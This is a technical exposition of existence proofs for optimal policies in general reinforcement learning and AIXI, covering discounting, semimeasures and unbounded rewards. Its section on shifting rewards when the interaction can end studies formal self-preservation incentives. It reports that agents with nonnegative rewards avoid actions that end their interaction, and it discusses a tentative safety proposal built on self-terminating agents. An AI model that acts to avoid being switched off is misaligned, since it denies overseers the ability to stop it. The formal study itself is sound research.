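# When optimal policies exist and how computable they are: rewards, discounting and AIXI

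## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, a number that they receive at every step and that measures how well they are doing. Most work in the field assumes an environment that is small, is fully visible or lets the agent recover from mistakes. General reinforcement learning drops those assumptions. Its central agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a program could describe, with more weight on simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

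AIXI is used as an upper bound, and few people propose to build it as it stands. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they see a wide gap between the theory and present practice. Such a limit requires that there be a best way to act. For an agent with an unlimited future, whether one exists depends on how large rewards can get, how the agent weighs late rewards against early ones, and how many actions it has.

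### The interaction

At each time step t, the agent picks an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The history is the finite record of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The robot's electronics run at fixed frequencies, so dividing time into steps is reasonable, though it looks a little artificial in a continuous world.

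A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every history, including histories the agent would never reach by following it. Policies may also randomise. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. The only structural requirement is that a percept cannot depend on the agent's future actions.

Environments can be very simple. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes one in which a diner chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. The reward depends only on tonight's choice and last night's dish. If the observation records the last dish, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action.

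Many real environments do not fit that model. Some are only partially observable. Leike gives the example of a shopper who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the supermarket shows it. Most environments also don't let the agent start again, as a video game does after a loss. A robot that drives off a cliff may have no way back. An environment is ergodic if, under any policy, the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time. General reinforcement learning assumes neither full observability nor ergodicity, and it allows infinitely many states. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) restores the Markov property by treating the whole history as the state, but then every state occurs at most once.

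One remaining simplification is that the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whose mind the game cannot rewrite. This is accurate for a chess program but doubtful for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

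### Value, and the best value

The agent wants a large total reward, but over an unlimited future the total may be infinite for many policies at once, and then it cannot rank them. The usual remedy is a discount sequence γ: nonnegative weights γ_1, γ_2, … on the rewards at each step, with a finite sum. The discount tail Γ_t is the weight that remains from step t onward:

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

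With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, Γ_1 is 1 and Γ_2 is 1/2. A fixed lifetime is the special case in which the weights are equal up to some step m and zero afterwards. Genewein and colleagues note that no weighting is uniquely correct, so whoever specifies the agent has to choose one.

The value of a policy π in environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is the expected discounted reward from there on, divided by the tail:

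V^π_ν(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h ]

Here E is the expectation when actions come from π and percepts from ν. If no weight remains, the value is zero by convention. Dividing by Γ_t does not change which of two policies is better at h. It keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards are, and puts early and late values on the same scale. Without it, the value of even a perfect future would shrink towards zero as the remaining weight did, and eventually every policy would count as nearly optimal.

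The optimal value at h is the supremum of V^π_ν(h) over all policies π, meaning the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. An optimal policy is one whose value equals the optimal value at every history. For ε > 0, an ε-optimal policy is one whose value is within ε of the optimal value at every history. The requirement to meet the condition at every history matters more for ε-optimal policies than for optimal ones. Leike observes that a policy with exactly the optimal value at the start must act optimally on every history it can reach. But a policy within ε of the optimal value at the start may still lose all further reward after some history whose probability is below ε.

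The definition uses a supremum and not a maximum because there may be no policy that reaches the supremum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The first time it takes action 1, at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, and all other rewards are zero. Taking action 1 for the first time at step 10 earns 0.9, and at step 100 it earns 0.99. The supremum is 1, but no policy reaches it. Waiting one more step always earns more, so an agent that keeps waiting for this reason never takes action 1 and gets nothing. There are still ε-optimal policies, for instance "take action 1 at the first step later than 1/ε".

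*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) adopts the standard assumptions in work on AIXI: rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount sequence is summable, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Lattimore and Hutter proved that under these assumptions an optimal policy exists in every environment. Results about AIXI rely on the same assumptions unless stated otherwise.

### A two-step calculation

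A procedure called expectimax gives the optimal policy for a known environment and a finite lifetime. Hutter draws it as a tree with alternating layers of actions and percepts. The procedure works backwards from the last step, taking the maximum wherever the agent chooses and the probability-weighted average wherever the environment responds.

In an invented example, the environment lasts two steps, each with weight 1, so Γ_1 = 2 and Γ_2 = 1. The actions are left and right, and the observation is the colour of a lamp.

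| First action | Reward at once | Lamp (probability) | Reward if left next | Reward if right next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4 | dark (1) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| right | 0.1 | green (0.6) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| right | 0.1 | red (0.4) | 0.7 | 0 |

We can find the optimal policy by working backward from the second step. After a dark lamp, the better action is left, which earns 0.5. After green it is right, which earns 1.0, and after red it is left, which earns 0.7. Going left first therefore earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while going right first earns an expected 0.1 + (0.6 × 1.0) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.98. So the optimal first action is right, and the optimal value at the start is 0.98/2 = 0.49. The full policy also says what to do after going left and seeing a dark lamp, although an agent that follows it never reaches that situation.

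Averages and maxima must alternate in the order of events, or the calculation misses the value the agent gains by responding to the lamp. Suppose the agent had to choose its second action before it saw the lamp. After going right, its best choice would be to go right again, worth 0.6 on average, for a total of only 0.7, and left would have been the better start. A greedy agent, which considers only the next reward, would also go left. Hutter uses chess to warn against greed. If the only reward comes for winning, an agent that maximises the next reward has no basis for choosing between moves for most of the game.

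The optimal policy also depends on the weights, even in the same environment. Halving the weight on the second step changes the totals to 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 for left and 0.1 + 0.44 = 0.54 for right, so left becomes optimal.

### Beliefs that do not add up to one

Expectimax needs the environment's probabilities, and AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It therefore runs the same calculation on a weighted average of candidates. The candidates are all the lower semicomputable environments. A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces a rising series of estimates that converges to the right value, with no indication of how much error is left. The average is the universal mixture ξ:

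ξ(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t)

The weights w_ν are positive and sum to at most one. The conventional choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, its initial weight is about a thousandth of the other's. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave them high probability, and the weight of any deterministic environment that would have produced different percepts falls to zero.

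After some histories, the probabilities that ξ assigns to the possible next percepts add up to less than one. This shortfall makes ξ a semimeasure rather than a measure.

The shortfall comes from programs that stop printing percepts. Up to a constant factor, ξ equals the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print the percepts e_1…e_t when they read the actions a_1…a_t. We can estimate this sum by running all programs in rotation and adding each program's weight once it has printed the required percepts. The running total only rises, so ξ is lower semicomputable. A program that prints three percepts and then loops forever adds to the probability of those three percepts but not to the probability of any fourth percept, so some probability is lost at step four.

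No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs beforehand. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be stuck or may be about to print, and a general method for telling which would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Wyeth and Hutter make the point in terms of prediction, saying that no algorithm can determine which programs compute probability measures, so the mixture has to include the defective ones too. Rescaling the probabilities at each step does make them add up to one. But for the version of the mixture that predicts sequences without acting, Leike and Hutter report that the rescaled probabilities are no longer lower semicomputable.

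Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies, meaning that it receives no further percepts and takes no further actions. They proved that replacing the missing probability with a move into a permanent state with zero reward leaves the value of every policy unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The death interpretation makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but the equivalence with a zero-reward state is a property of the value function and does not settle what one can infer about the world from a program that stops producing output.

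Either way, the shortfall can change which policy is best. In an example from the same paper by Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. (One reward exceeds 1, but halving both would not change the comparison.) The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 would have value 2 if its rewards always arrived. But the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^(−t) and has weight 2^(−t), so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is worse than always taking action 1. This calculation includes every reward that arrives before the end. A second definition of value treats interrupted histories differently, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that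 the two definitions disagree only for semimeasures.

### AIXI and its two relatives

AIXI is an optimal policy for the universal mixture ξ. For a lifetime of m steps, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition into one line. At step k, AIXI takes the action a_k that attains the first maximum in

max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

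where q runs over the programs that turn the actions a_1…a_m into the percepts e_1…e_m, and ℓ(q) is the length of q. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax tree, the bracket is the total future reward, and the last sum is the mixture.

AINU is an optimal policy for a lower semicomputable environment ν, which may be a semimeasure. AIMU is an optimal policy for an environment μ that is a probability measure, so percepts never run out. AIXI is a special case of AINU because ξ is lower semicomputable, but not of AIMU, because ξ is not a measure. An upper bound on the difficulty of AINU in every environment therefore applies to AIXI too. A proof that AINU is hard in some particular environment doesn't show that AIXI is hard, since ξ might be easier.

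Each of these definitions can allow more than one optimal policy, since two actions may tie for the highest value. AIXI also depends on the universal Turing machine (the idealised computer that runs the programs), because the machine determines which programs are short. Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike's results weaken that claim considerably, because for some choices of machine AIXI keeps following a bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward according to ξ, so the guarantee depends on how good ξ is.

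Even so, an agent that is optimal by its own beliefs is a well-defined goal, if it exists. With a fixed lifetime, the calculation can start from the last layer of the tree, but the sum over programs is infinite and some programs never produce an output. With an unlimited future, the tree also has no last layer. Does some policy reach the optimal value at every history, or is there only a sequence of policies that come closer and closer to it? If such a policy exists, what would it take to compute it?

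## The conditions that guarantee an optimal policy

With a fixed lifetime and finite sets of actions and percepts, expectimax always produces a deterministic optimal policy. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) makes the same point for Markov decision processes and adds that an infinite horizon, or an infinite set of states or actions, requires further assumptions about the rewards and the environment.

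*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that every environment has an optimal policy under the standard assumptions (rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum). Leike also assumes that a program can compute the discount weights, but that affects only how hard the policy is to compute.

### The proof

A function can fail to have a maximum in two ways. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because the point where the maximum would be is missing. If we add the point 1 but set f(1) = 0, there is still no maximum, because f(x) gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The extreme value theorem rules out both failures for a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. The theorem also holds for more general spaces, with compactness in place of "closed and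 bounded". So the proof has to show that the space of policies is compact and that value is continuous on it.

Two policies are close if they agree for a long time. Their distance is e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they choose different actions after some history, and identical policies have distance zero. Policies that first differ at step 3 are about 0.05 apart, and those that first differ at step 10 are about 0.00005 apart. Any other positive quantity that shrinks to zero as T grows would also work.

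**Compactness.** There are only finitely many policies for the first t steps. With two actions and two percepts, for example, there is one empty history, four histories of length one and sixteen of length two. A policy for the first three steps chooses one of two actions after each of these 21 histories, so there are 2^21, or about two million, such policies.

In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many share the same first action, because there are finitely many first actions. Among those, infinitely many also make the same choices at step 2, and among those, infinitely many make the same choices at step 3, and so on. Together, the shared choices define a single policy π, and some subsequence of the sequence converges to π. The space of policies is therefore compact, which means that every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space.

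**Continuity.** Suppose that π and π′ agree before step t. They then give the same probabilities to everything that happens before step t, and so the same expected rewards up to that point. The rewards from step t onward have total weight Γ_t, and each lies between 0 and 1, so neither policy can gain more than Γ_t over the other. Dividing by Γ_1 gives the difference in value at the start:

|V^π_ν − V^π′_ν| ≤ Γ_t / Γ_1

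With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, two policies that agree for the first ten steps differ in value by at most 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Γ_t shrinks to zero because the weights are summable, so policies that agree for long enough have values as close as we like. Leike gives the same bound for later histories. If two policies agree from step t through step m − 1, their values at step t differ by at most Γ_m/Γ_t.

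There is a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. The policy space is compact, so a subsequence converges to some policy π. The value function is continuous, so the value of π is the limit of the values along that subsequence. That limit is the supremum, so π is optimal.

This proof does not show how to find π. The compactness step requires knowing which first action infinitely many policies share, and we cannot determine that by inspecting finitely many policies in the sequence.

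Lattimore and Hutter define environments as probability distributions, but AIXI's mixture ξ is a semimeasure. The proof still works if value counts every reward that arrives before an interruption, as it does here. Missing probability only removes rewards, so the rewards from step t onward still add between zero and Γ_t to the value. AIXI therefore exists under the standard assumptions.

An optimal policy still exists when policies can be randomised. *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* proves this for geometric weights (γ, γ², γ³ and so on). It cuts the future off at a finite horizon, shows that nearby policies do about equally well up to that point, and uses the discounting to bound the rewards after it. It also shows that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, because a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its value is an average of theirs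 that cannot exceed the best of them. The post wrongly treats this mixture as countable, since a policy that flips a coin at every step mixes uncountably many deterministic policies. Replacing the sum with an integral fixes the argument.

### From the first step to every history

The proof so far gives a policy with the highest value at the start, but an optimal policy must have the highest value at every history, including those it never reaches.

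To close this gap, we can build the policy one action at a time. Write V*(h) for the optimal value at a history h that leads up to step t. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits value into the next reward and the best value available afterwards:

V*(h) = max_a (1/Γ_t) Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · (γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} V*(h a e))

Here r is the reward in the percept e. Let π* be a policy that takes, at every history, an action that attains this maximum. There is always such an action, because there are only finitely many to compare. (Once no weight remains, every value is zero and any action will do.)

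Suppose the agent follows π* for n steps from h and then switches to a policy whose value is as close to optimal as we like. Each of the n actions attains the maximum, so this combined policy has value V*(h), up to an arbitrarily small error. Following π* forever agrees with the combined policy for the first n steps, so their values differ by at most Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t. This ratio goes to zero as n grows, so π* has value exactly V*(h). Since h was arbitrary, π* is optimal from every history.

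This argument uses the finite number of actions, but it would still hold with a countably infinite set of percepts. Lattimore and Hutter warn that without their assumption of finitely many actions and observations, we would have to settle for ε-optimal policies. For discounted reward, this is because of infinitely many actions, not countably many observations.

### Waiting forever

Without discounting, policies can converge to one whose value is lower than the limit of their values. This happens with the earlier agent, which receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first acting at step t. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the same rewards to compare finite lifetimes with an infinite one. An agent that lives for m steps should wait and act at step m. As m grows, these optimal policies converge, in the distance defined above, to the policy that never acts. Their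 values rise towards 1, but the policy that never acts has value 0.

The space of policies is still compact here because the agent has only two actions, but continuity fails. As the lifetime grows, the policies that are optimal for each finite lifetime converge to the worst policy available.

Any summable discount sequence restores the optimum. With geometric weights, first acting at step t earns γ^t(1 − 1/t) before normalisation. This is largest at step 4 for γ = 0.9, and at steps 10 and 11 equally for γ = 0.99. A more patient agent waits longer but still acts after finitely many steps.

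An optimal policy can exist even when value is not continuous in the policy. Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 the first time it acts, still without discounting. The value again jumps from 1 to 0 at the policy that never acts, but every policy that acts at some point is optimal. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that such jumps in Markov decision processes occur only on the boundary of the set of randomised policies, where some action has probability zero. In this example, an agent that acts with probability p at every step eventually collects the reward for any p above zero, so the value falls to 0 only at p = 0, which is on that boundary. The paper also proves that if rewards are nonnegative, value is continuous at the optimal policies.

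Value has a maximum on a compact space of policies if it never drops in the limit, even if it jumps upwards. This makes undiscounted problems easier to handle when rewards are never positive than when they are never negative. Suppose that every reward is zero or negative, and take policies that converge to π and whose totals approach the supremum. Each policy's total over the first n steps is at least its full total, because later rewards can't raise it. The n-step total is continuous, so the n-step total of π is at least the supremum. This holds for every n, so the full total of π is also at least the supremum, and π is optimal at the start. With finitely many actions, an agent whose rewards are never positive therefore has an optimal policy even without discounting.

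### Infinitely many actions

Discounting does not guarantee an optimal policy if there is no best action. Suppose the actions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step. The supremum of the value is 1, but no policy reaches it, because every reward is below 1. A policy that always takes the same action n is ε-optimal if n is larger than 1/ε.

This time the actions approach a limit that isn't itself an action. If we add a limit action with reward 1, it becomes the optimum. If we add one with reward 0 instead, the set of actions is compact, but the reward drops at the limit and there is still no optimal policy.

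*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives an example of such a drop in a problem with discount factor β. The actions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their limit 0. Action 1/n leads with probability q_n to a state that pays n, and otherwise to a state that pays 1. Action 0 always leads to the state that pays 1. If q_n is 1/n, the expected discounted payoff of action 1/n is β(2 − 1/n), which approaches 2β as n grows, but action 0 earns only β. The payoffs in this example have no upper bound, but the simpler example above fails in the same way with rewards between 0 and 1.

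With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist, but an ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0 if rewards are bounded, weights are summable and there are at most countably many percepts. At step k, the agent can choose an action whose value is within ε/2^k of the supremum over all actions. From any history onward, these shortfalls add up to at most ε.

Leike suggests compact sets as a natural way to relax the assumption that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. A motor that a robot can run at any strength from zero to full power would qualify, if what happens next varies continuously with the strength. He also defends finite sets as realistic, because an agent with finite sets takes in and sends out only a finite amount of information at each step.

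### Weights without a finite sum

An agent may not need discounting if the environment itself makes late rewards small. Lattimore and Hutter therefore state their theorem for arbitrary weights, with an extra condition on the rewards that are still to come. Write R_t(π) for the expected weighted reward that policy π collects from step t onward. The condition differs between the two versions of their work:

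| Version | Condition as t grows |
|---|---|
| 2011 | R_t(π) tends to 0 for each policy π |
| 2013 | the supremum of R_t(π) over all policies tends to 0 |

The waiting example shows that the 2011 condition is too weak. Let every weight be 1. A policy that first acts at step s receives nothing afterwards, so R_t(π) is zero for every t after s. For the policy that never acts, R_t(π) is always zero. Every policy therefore satisfies the condition. The rewards also lie between 0 and 1, and there are two actions, but no policy is optimal. The theorem as Lattimore and Hutter stated it in 2011 is therefore false for non-summable weights. Their paper contains a similar example, an environment with one-off rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which they use to illustrate agents that keep changing their plans.

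The counterexample also works with only two rewards, 0 and 1, instead of infinitely many. Acting at step t could give a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and 0 otherwise, which leaves every expected value the same.

The 2011 proof goes wrong in the continuity step. If π and π′ agree before step t, their values differ by at most R_t(π) + R_t(π′). The 2011 condition makes R_t(π′) shrink as t grows only if π′ stays fixed, but proving continuity at π requires letting π′ approach π, so π′ changes with t. For example, if π never acts and π′ first acts at step t, the two agree before step t, but R_t(π′) is 1 − 1/t, which does not shrink as t grows.

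With the supremum, one bound covers all policies and the proof works. The waiting example fails this condition, as it should, because the supremum of R_t(π) is 1 at every step. Summable weights always meet the stronger condition, since rewards are at most 1 and so R_t(π) ≤ Γ_t for every policy. The flaw therefore does not affect the standard case or AIXI.

Unlike the uniform condition, a cap on the total reward does not guarantee an optimal policy. The waiting example has no optimal policy, even though the agent never receives more than 1 in total.

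Lattimore and Hutter call the uniform condition necessary to guarantee an optimal policy, which is too strong if it means that every environment with an optimal policy must satisfy it. The one-off reward of 1 for acting at any time is a counterexample, because optimal policies exist although the supremum of R_t(π) stays at 1. They are right that without the condition there may not even be ε-optimal policies. Suppose first acting at step t brings a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps. Every policy collects a finite total, but the totals have no upper limit, so no policy comes within ε of the supremum.

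### Goals other than discounted reward

The compactness proof does not require the goal to be a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum with a utility function u, which assigns a number to every finite or infinite history. Their version of AIXI maximises expected utility, and they require u to be continuous, which means that for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps get arbitrarily close to its own utility as n grows.

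Discounted reward meets this condition, because two histories that share their first n steps differ by at most Γ_{n+1} in their discounted totals. The undiscounted waiting example does not, because an agent that waits for n steps and then acts gets a utility close to 1, while an agent that waits forever gets exactly 0, even though their histories share the first n steps.

Wyeth and Hutter infer the existence of an optimal policy in a single sentence, from compactness and continuity, by analogy with the theorem above. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's post about an updated version, describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. The missing steps are short:

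1. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, then for every ε there is a single n such that any two histories with the same first n steps differ in utility by at most ε. If there were no such n, then for every n some n-step beginning would have continuations that differ by more than ε. Each shorter part of such a beginning would have the same defect. Since there are finitely many choices at each step, we could follow defective beginnings forever and trace out an infinite history at which u is not continuous.
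2. Two policies that agree for n steps give the same probabilities to the first n steps, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. This replaces the bound Γ_t/Γ_1.
3. Expected utility is therefore continuous on the compact space of policies, and it reaches its maximum.

The finiteness of the percept set matters more here than for discounted reward. With infinitely many percepts, a continuous utility may need a different n for each history, and there may be no single n that works for all of them.

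As before, this gives a policy that is optimal at the start. Wyeth and Hutter note that such a policy remains optimal later, except after histories that have probability zero under it. A policy constructed action by action is optimal after those histories too.

The condition is easy to apply to goals stated in words. "Reach the charging station within 1,000 steps" gives a continuous utility, because the first 1,000 steps determine its value. "Reach the charging station eventually" does not, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later. With this second goal, there may be no optimal policy. If the robot has one attempt, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t when it sets off at step t, it can always improve its chances by waiting another step. A utility of 2^(−T) for arriving at step T, and 0 for never arriving, is continuous and favors early arrival, so waiting longer eventually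 stops being worthwhile.

When the goal is to avoid something, such as entering a flooded room, and there are finitely many actions, there is always a policy with the highest chance of never entering. This goal is not continuous either, because an agent that has stayed out for a million steps may enter on the next one. But the probability of staying out for n steps is at least the probability of staying out forever, just as the total cost over n steps is at most the full total. The argument for costs therefore applies here too.

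### A checklist for a new agent

- **Actions.** If there are finitely many, an action that attains the maximum exists at every history. If there are infinitely many, look for a compact set on which outcomes vary continuously, or settle for an ε-optimal policy.
- **Rewards.** Find fixed lower and upper bounds. Unbounded rewards need a separate analysis.
- **Weights.** Check that their sum is finite. If it isn't, find a bound on late rewards that covers all policies at once and shrinks to zero.
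- **Other goals.** Check that the early part of every history fixes its utility up to an error that shrinks to zero.
- **If a check fails.** An optimal policy may still exist. To find out, look for policies whose values rise towards a level that their limit does not reach.

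## How far the bound on rewards can be relaxed

The standard assumptions keep every reward between 0 and 1, and recent statements of AIXI such as *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still do. If the environment is a probability measure, any other fixed range works equally well. For example, adding 50 to rewards that run from −50 to 150 and dividing by 200 puts them between 0 and 1. In general, replacing every reward r with cr + d, where c is positive, changes the value V of every policy to cV + d, because the discount weights divided by Γ_t add up to 1. The optimal policies stay the same, as Leike notes, but a policy that was within ε of the optimum is now within cε.

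### Shifting rewards when the interaction can end

AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, and there the shift by d can change which policy is best. Multiplying by c is still harmless, since an ending is worth zero and c times zero is zero. But the agent receives the extra d only at steps that it reaches, so the new value is

cV + d·S

where S is the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls on steps whose percepts arrive. In a probability measure, S is 1 for every policy. In a semimeasure it depends on how much risk the policy takes.

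In the earlier example with a safe action 1 and an action 2 that ends the interaction half the time, S is 1 for the policy that always takes action 1 and 1/3 for the policy that always takes action 2.

| Added to every reward | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always taking 1 | Value of always taking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

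The preference switches once we subtract more than 1/2. It has already switched in the second row, where no reward is negative.

Martin and colleagues proved that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to end the interaction, as long as some other action has positive value. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever there is one. Death, meaning the end of the interaction, is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

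They tentatively suggest a use for this in AI safety. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, though they concede that a suicidal agent is also dangerous. The suggestion also works only if the missing probability matches a real chance of being switched off. Wyeth and Hutter's doubts about the death interpretation imply that an AIXI with negative rewards might pursue histories after which many programs in its mixture stop printing, even if nothing happens to the machine in those histories.

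Experience does not correct AIXI's estimate of the danger either. Suppose the true environment has a one-half chance of ending the interaction at every step. The mixture also contains a safe version that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each step the agent survives doubles the weight of the safe version relative to the true one, so after ten steps the ratio has grown by a factor of 1,024. The ratio never falls, because the agent never observes its own ending. Yet AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. A shift in the rewards can therefore still affect the choice between familiar and untried actions after it has stopped affecting the choice among familiar ones.

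If a designer models the ending as a permanent state with its own reward, and shifts that reward along with the others, shifting no longer changes which policies are optimal. The environment is then a probability measure, but the designer has to choose the ending's reward, which was fixed at zero under the semimeasure.

### Rewards that grow with time

The bound does not have to be the same at every step. Suppose that |r_t| ≤ B_t for some positive numbers B_1, B_2, … chosen in advance, and that the sum of γ_t·B_t is finite. Define new rewards and new weights by

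r′_t = r_t / B_t and γ′_t = γ_t · B_t

The product γ′_t·r′_t equals γ_t·r_t, so every policy has the same weighted total as before. The new rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the new weights have a finite sum. Rewards can now differ by 2, which doubles the bound in the compactness proof, but the proof still works and shows that an optimal policy exists. It doesn't require shifting the rewards, so it also covers semimeasures.

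If the largest possible reward doubles at every step, so that B_t = 2^t, and the weights are γ_t = γ^t, the sum of γ_t·B_t is the sum of (2γ)^t. At γ = 0.5 every term is 1 and the sum diverges. At γ = 0.4 the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, and their sum is 4.

For example, suppose an agent may act only once and receives 2^t(1 − 1/t) for acting at step t. At γ = 0.5 the weighted reward is 1 − 1/t, so, as in the waiting problem, acting one step later is always better and no optimal policy exists. At γ = 0.4 the weighted reward is 0.8^t(1 − 1/t), and the best time to act is step 3. If the bound B_t grows more slowly, as a polynomial in t, the sum of γ^t B_t is finite for every γ below 1.

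A single finite set of percepts allows only finitely many rewards, so the rewards automatically have a fixed bound. Rewards can grow without bound only if the set of percepts is infinite or grows with time. Rescaling preserves optimal policies, but it does not preserve ε-optimal ones. In the example with γ = 0.4, the new discount tail at step t is 3·2^t times the old one, so an error of ε in the rescaled value is an error of 3·2^t·ε in the original.

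### Rewards that grow with the state

In many Markov decision processes, rewards depend on the state and can grow without limit over time. The cost of keeping customers waiting, for example, grows with the length of the queue. In the 1970s, operations researchers looked for conditions that would cover such cases. Harrison's *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (1972) bounds how far the expected reward at the next step can differ from the reward just received. Expected rewards then grow at most linearly, so their geometrically discounted sum stays finite. Harrison allowed countably many actions and obtained ε-optimal policies.

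Lippman (1973), in *Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards*, numbered the states 0, 1, 2, … and let the reward grow polynomially with the state number, which each transition could raise by at most N. If transitions happen at fixed intervals, an agent that starts in state n can be no higher than state n + tN after t steps. Its rewards are therefore bounded by a polynomial in t, so the rule for growing rewards applies directly.

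Lippman's 1975 paper, *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, dropped the limit on jumps and restricted the average jump instead. It uses a function w of the state, with w at least 1, and requires that rewards are at most M·w^m in size and that the expected value of w^n after one transition is at most (w + b)^n, for each n from 1 to m. van Nunen and Wessels (1978), in *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, showed that a simpler and weaker pair of conditions is enough. For some positive function v of the state, some constant M and some ρ below 1, every state x and action a must satisfy

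|r(x, a)| ≤ M·v(x) and β·E[v(x′) | x, a] ≤ ρ·v(x)

where β is the discount factor and x′ is the next state. Applying the second inequality k times shows that the discounted expected reward k steps ahead is at most M·ρ^k·v(x) under any policy. Late rewards therefore shrink to zero at a rate that covers all policies at once, even if a single reward at a given step can be arbitrarily large.

They apply this to a queue whose server can be switched off, with a holding cost proportional to the number n of customers. The weight v = n + c works if c is large enough. With the server off, the queue grows by one, so the second inequality is β(n + 1 + c) ≤ ρ(n + c), which is hardest to satisfy when the queue is empty. For β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.99, c must be at least 10. Without the constant, an empty queue would have zero weight and the inequality would fail.

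Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, objects that conditions of this kind limit the fastest growth in any state, when only average growth should matter. Suppose rewards are at most the agent's wealth, which can grow by 20% in an expansion and shrinks by 10% in a recession, and each period is equally likely to be followed by either. With β = 0.9 and wealth as the weight, an expansion gives 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the inequality fails. The average over both regimes is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, which satisfies Toda's condition. (When regimes persist, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix takes the place of this simple average.)

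A better weight would also have solved the problem. If v is four times wealth in an expansion and three times wealth in a recession, the older inequality holds in both regimes with ρ = 0.945. With Toda's method, the modeller does not have to search for that weight, but in this example the method does not solve a problem that the older inequality could not.

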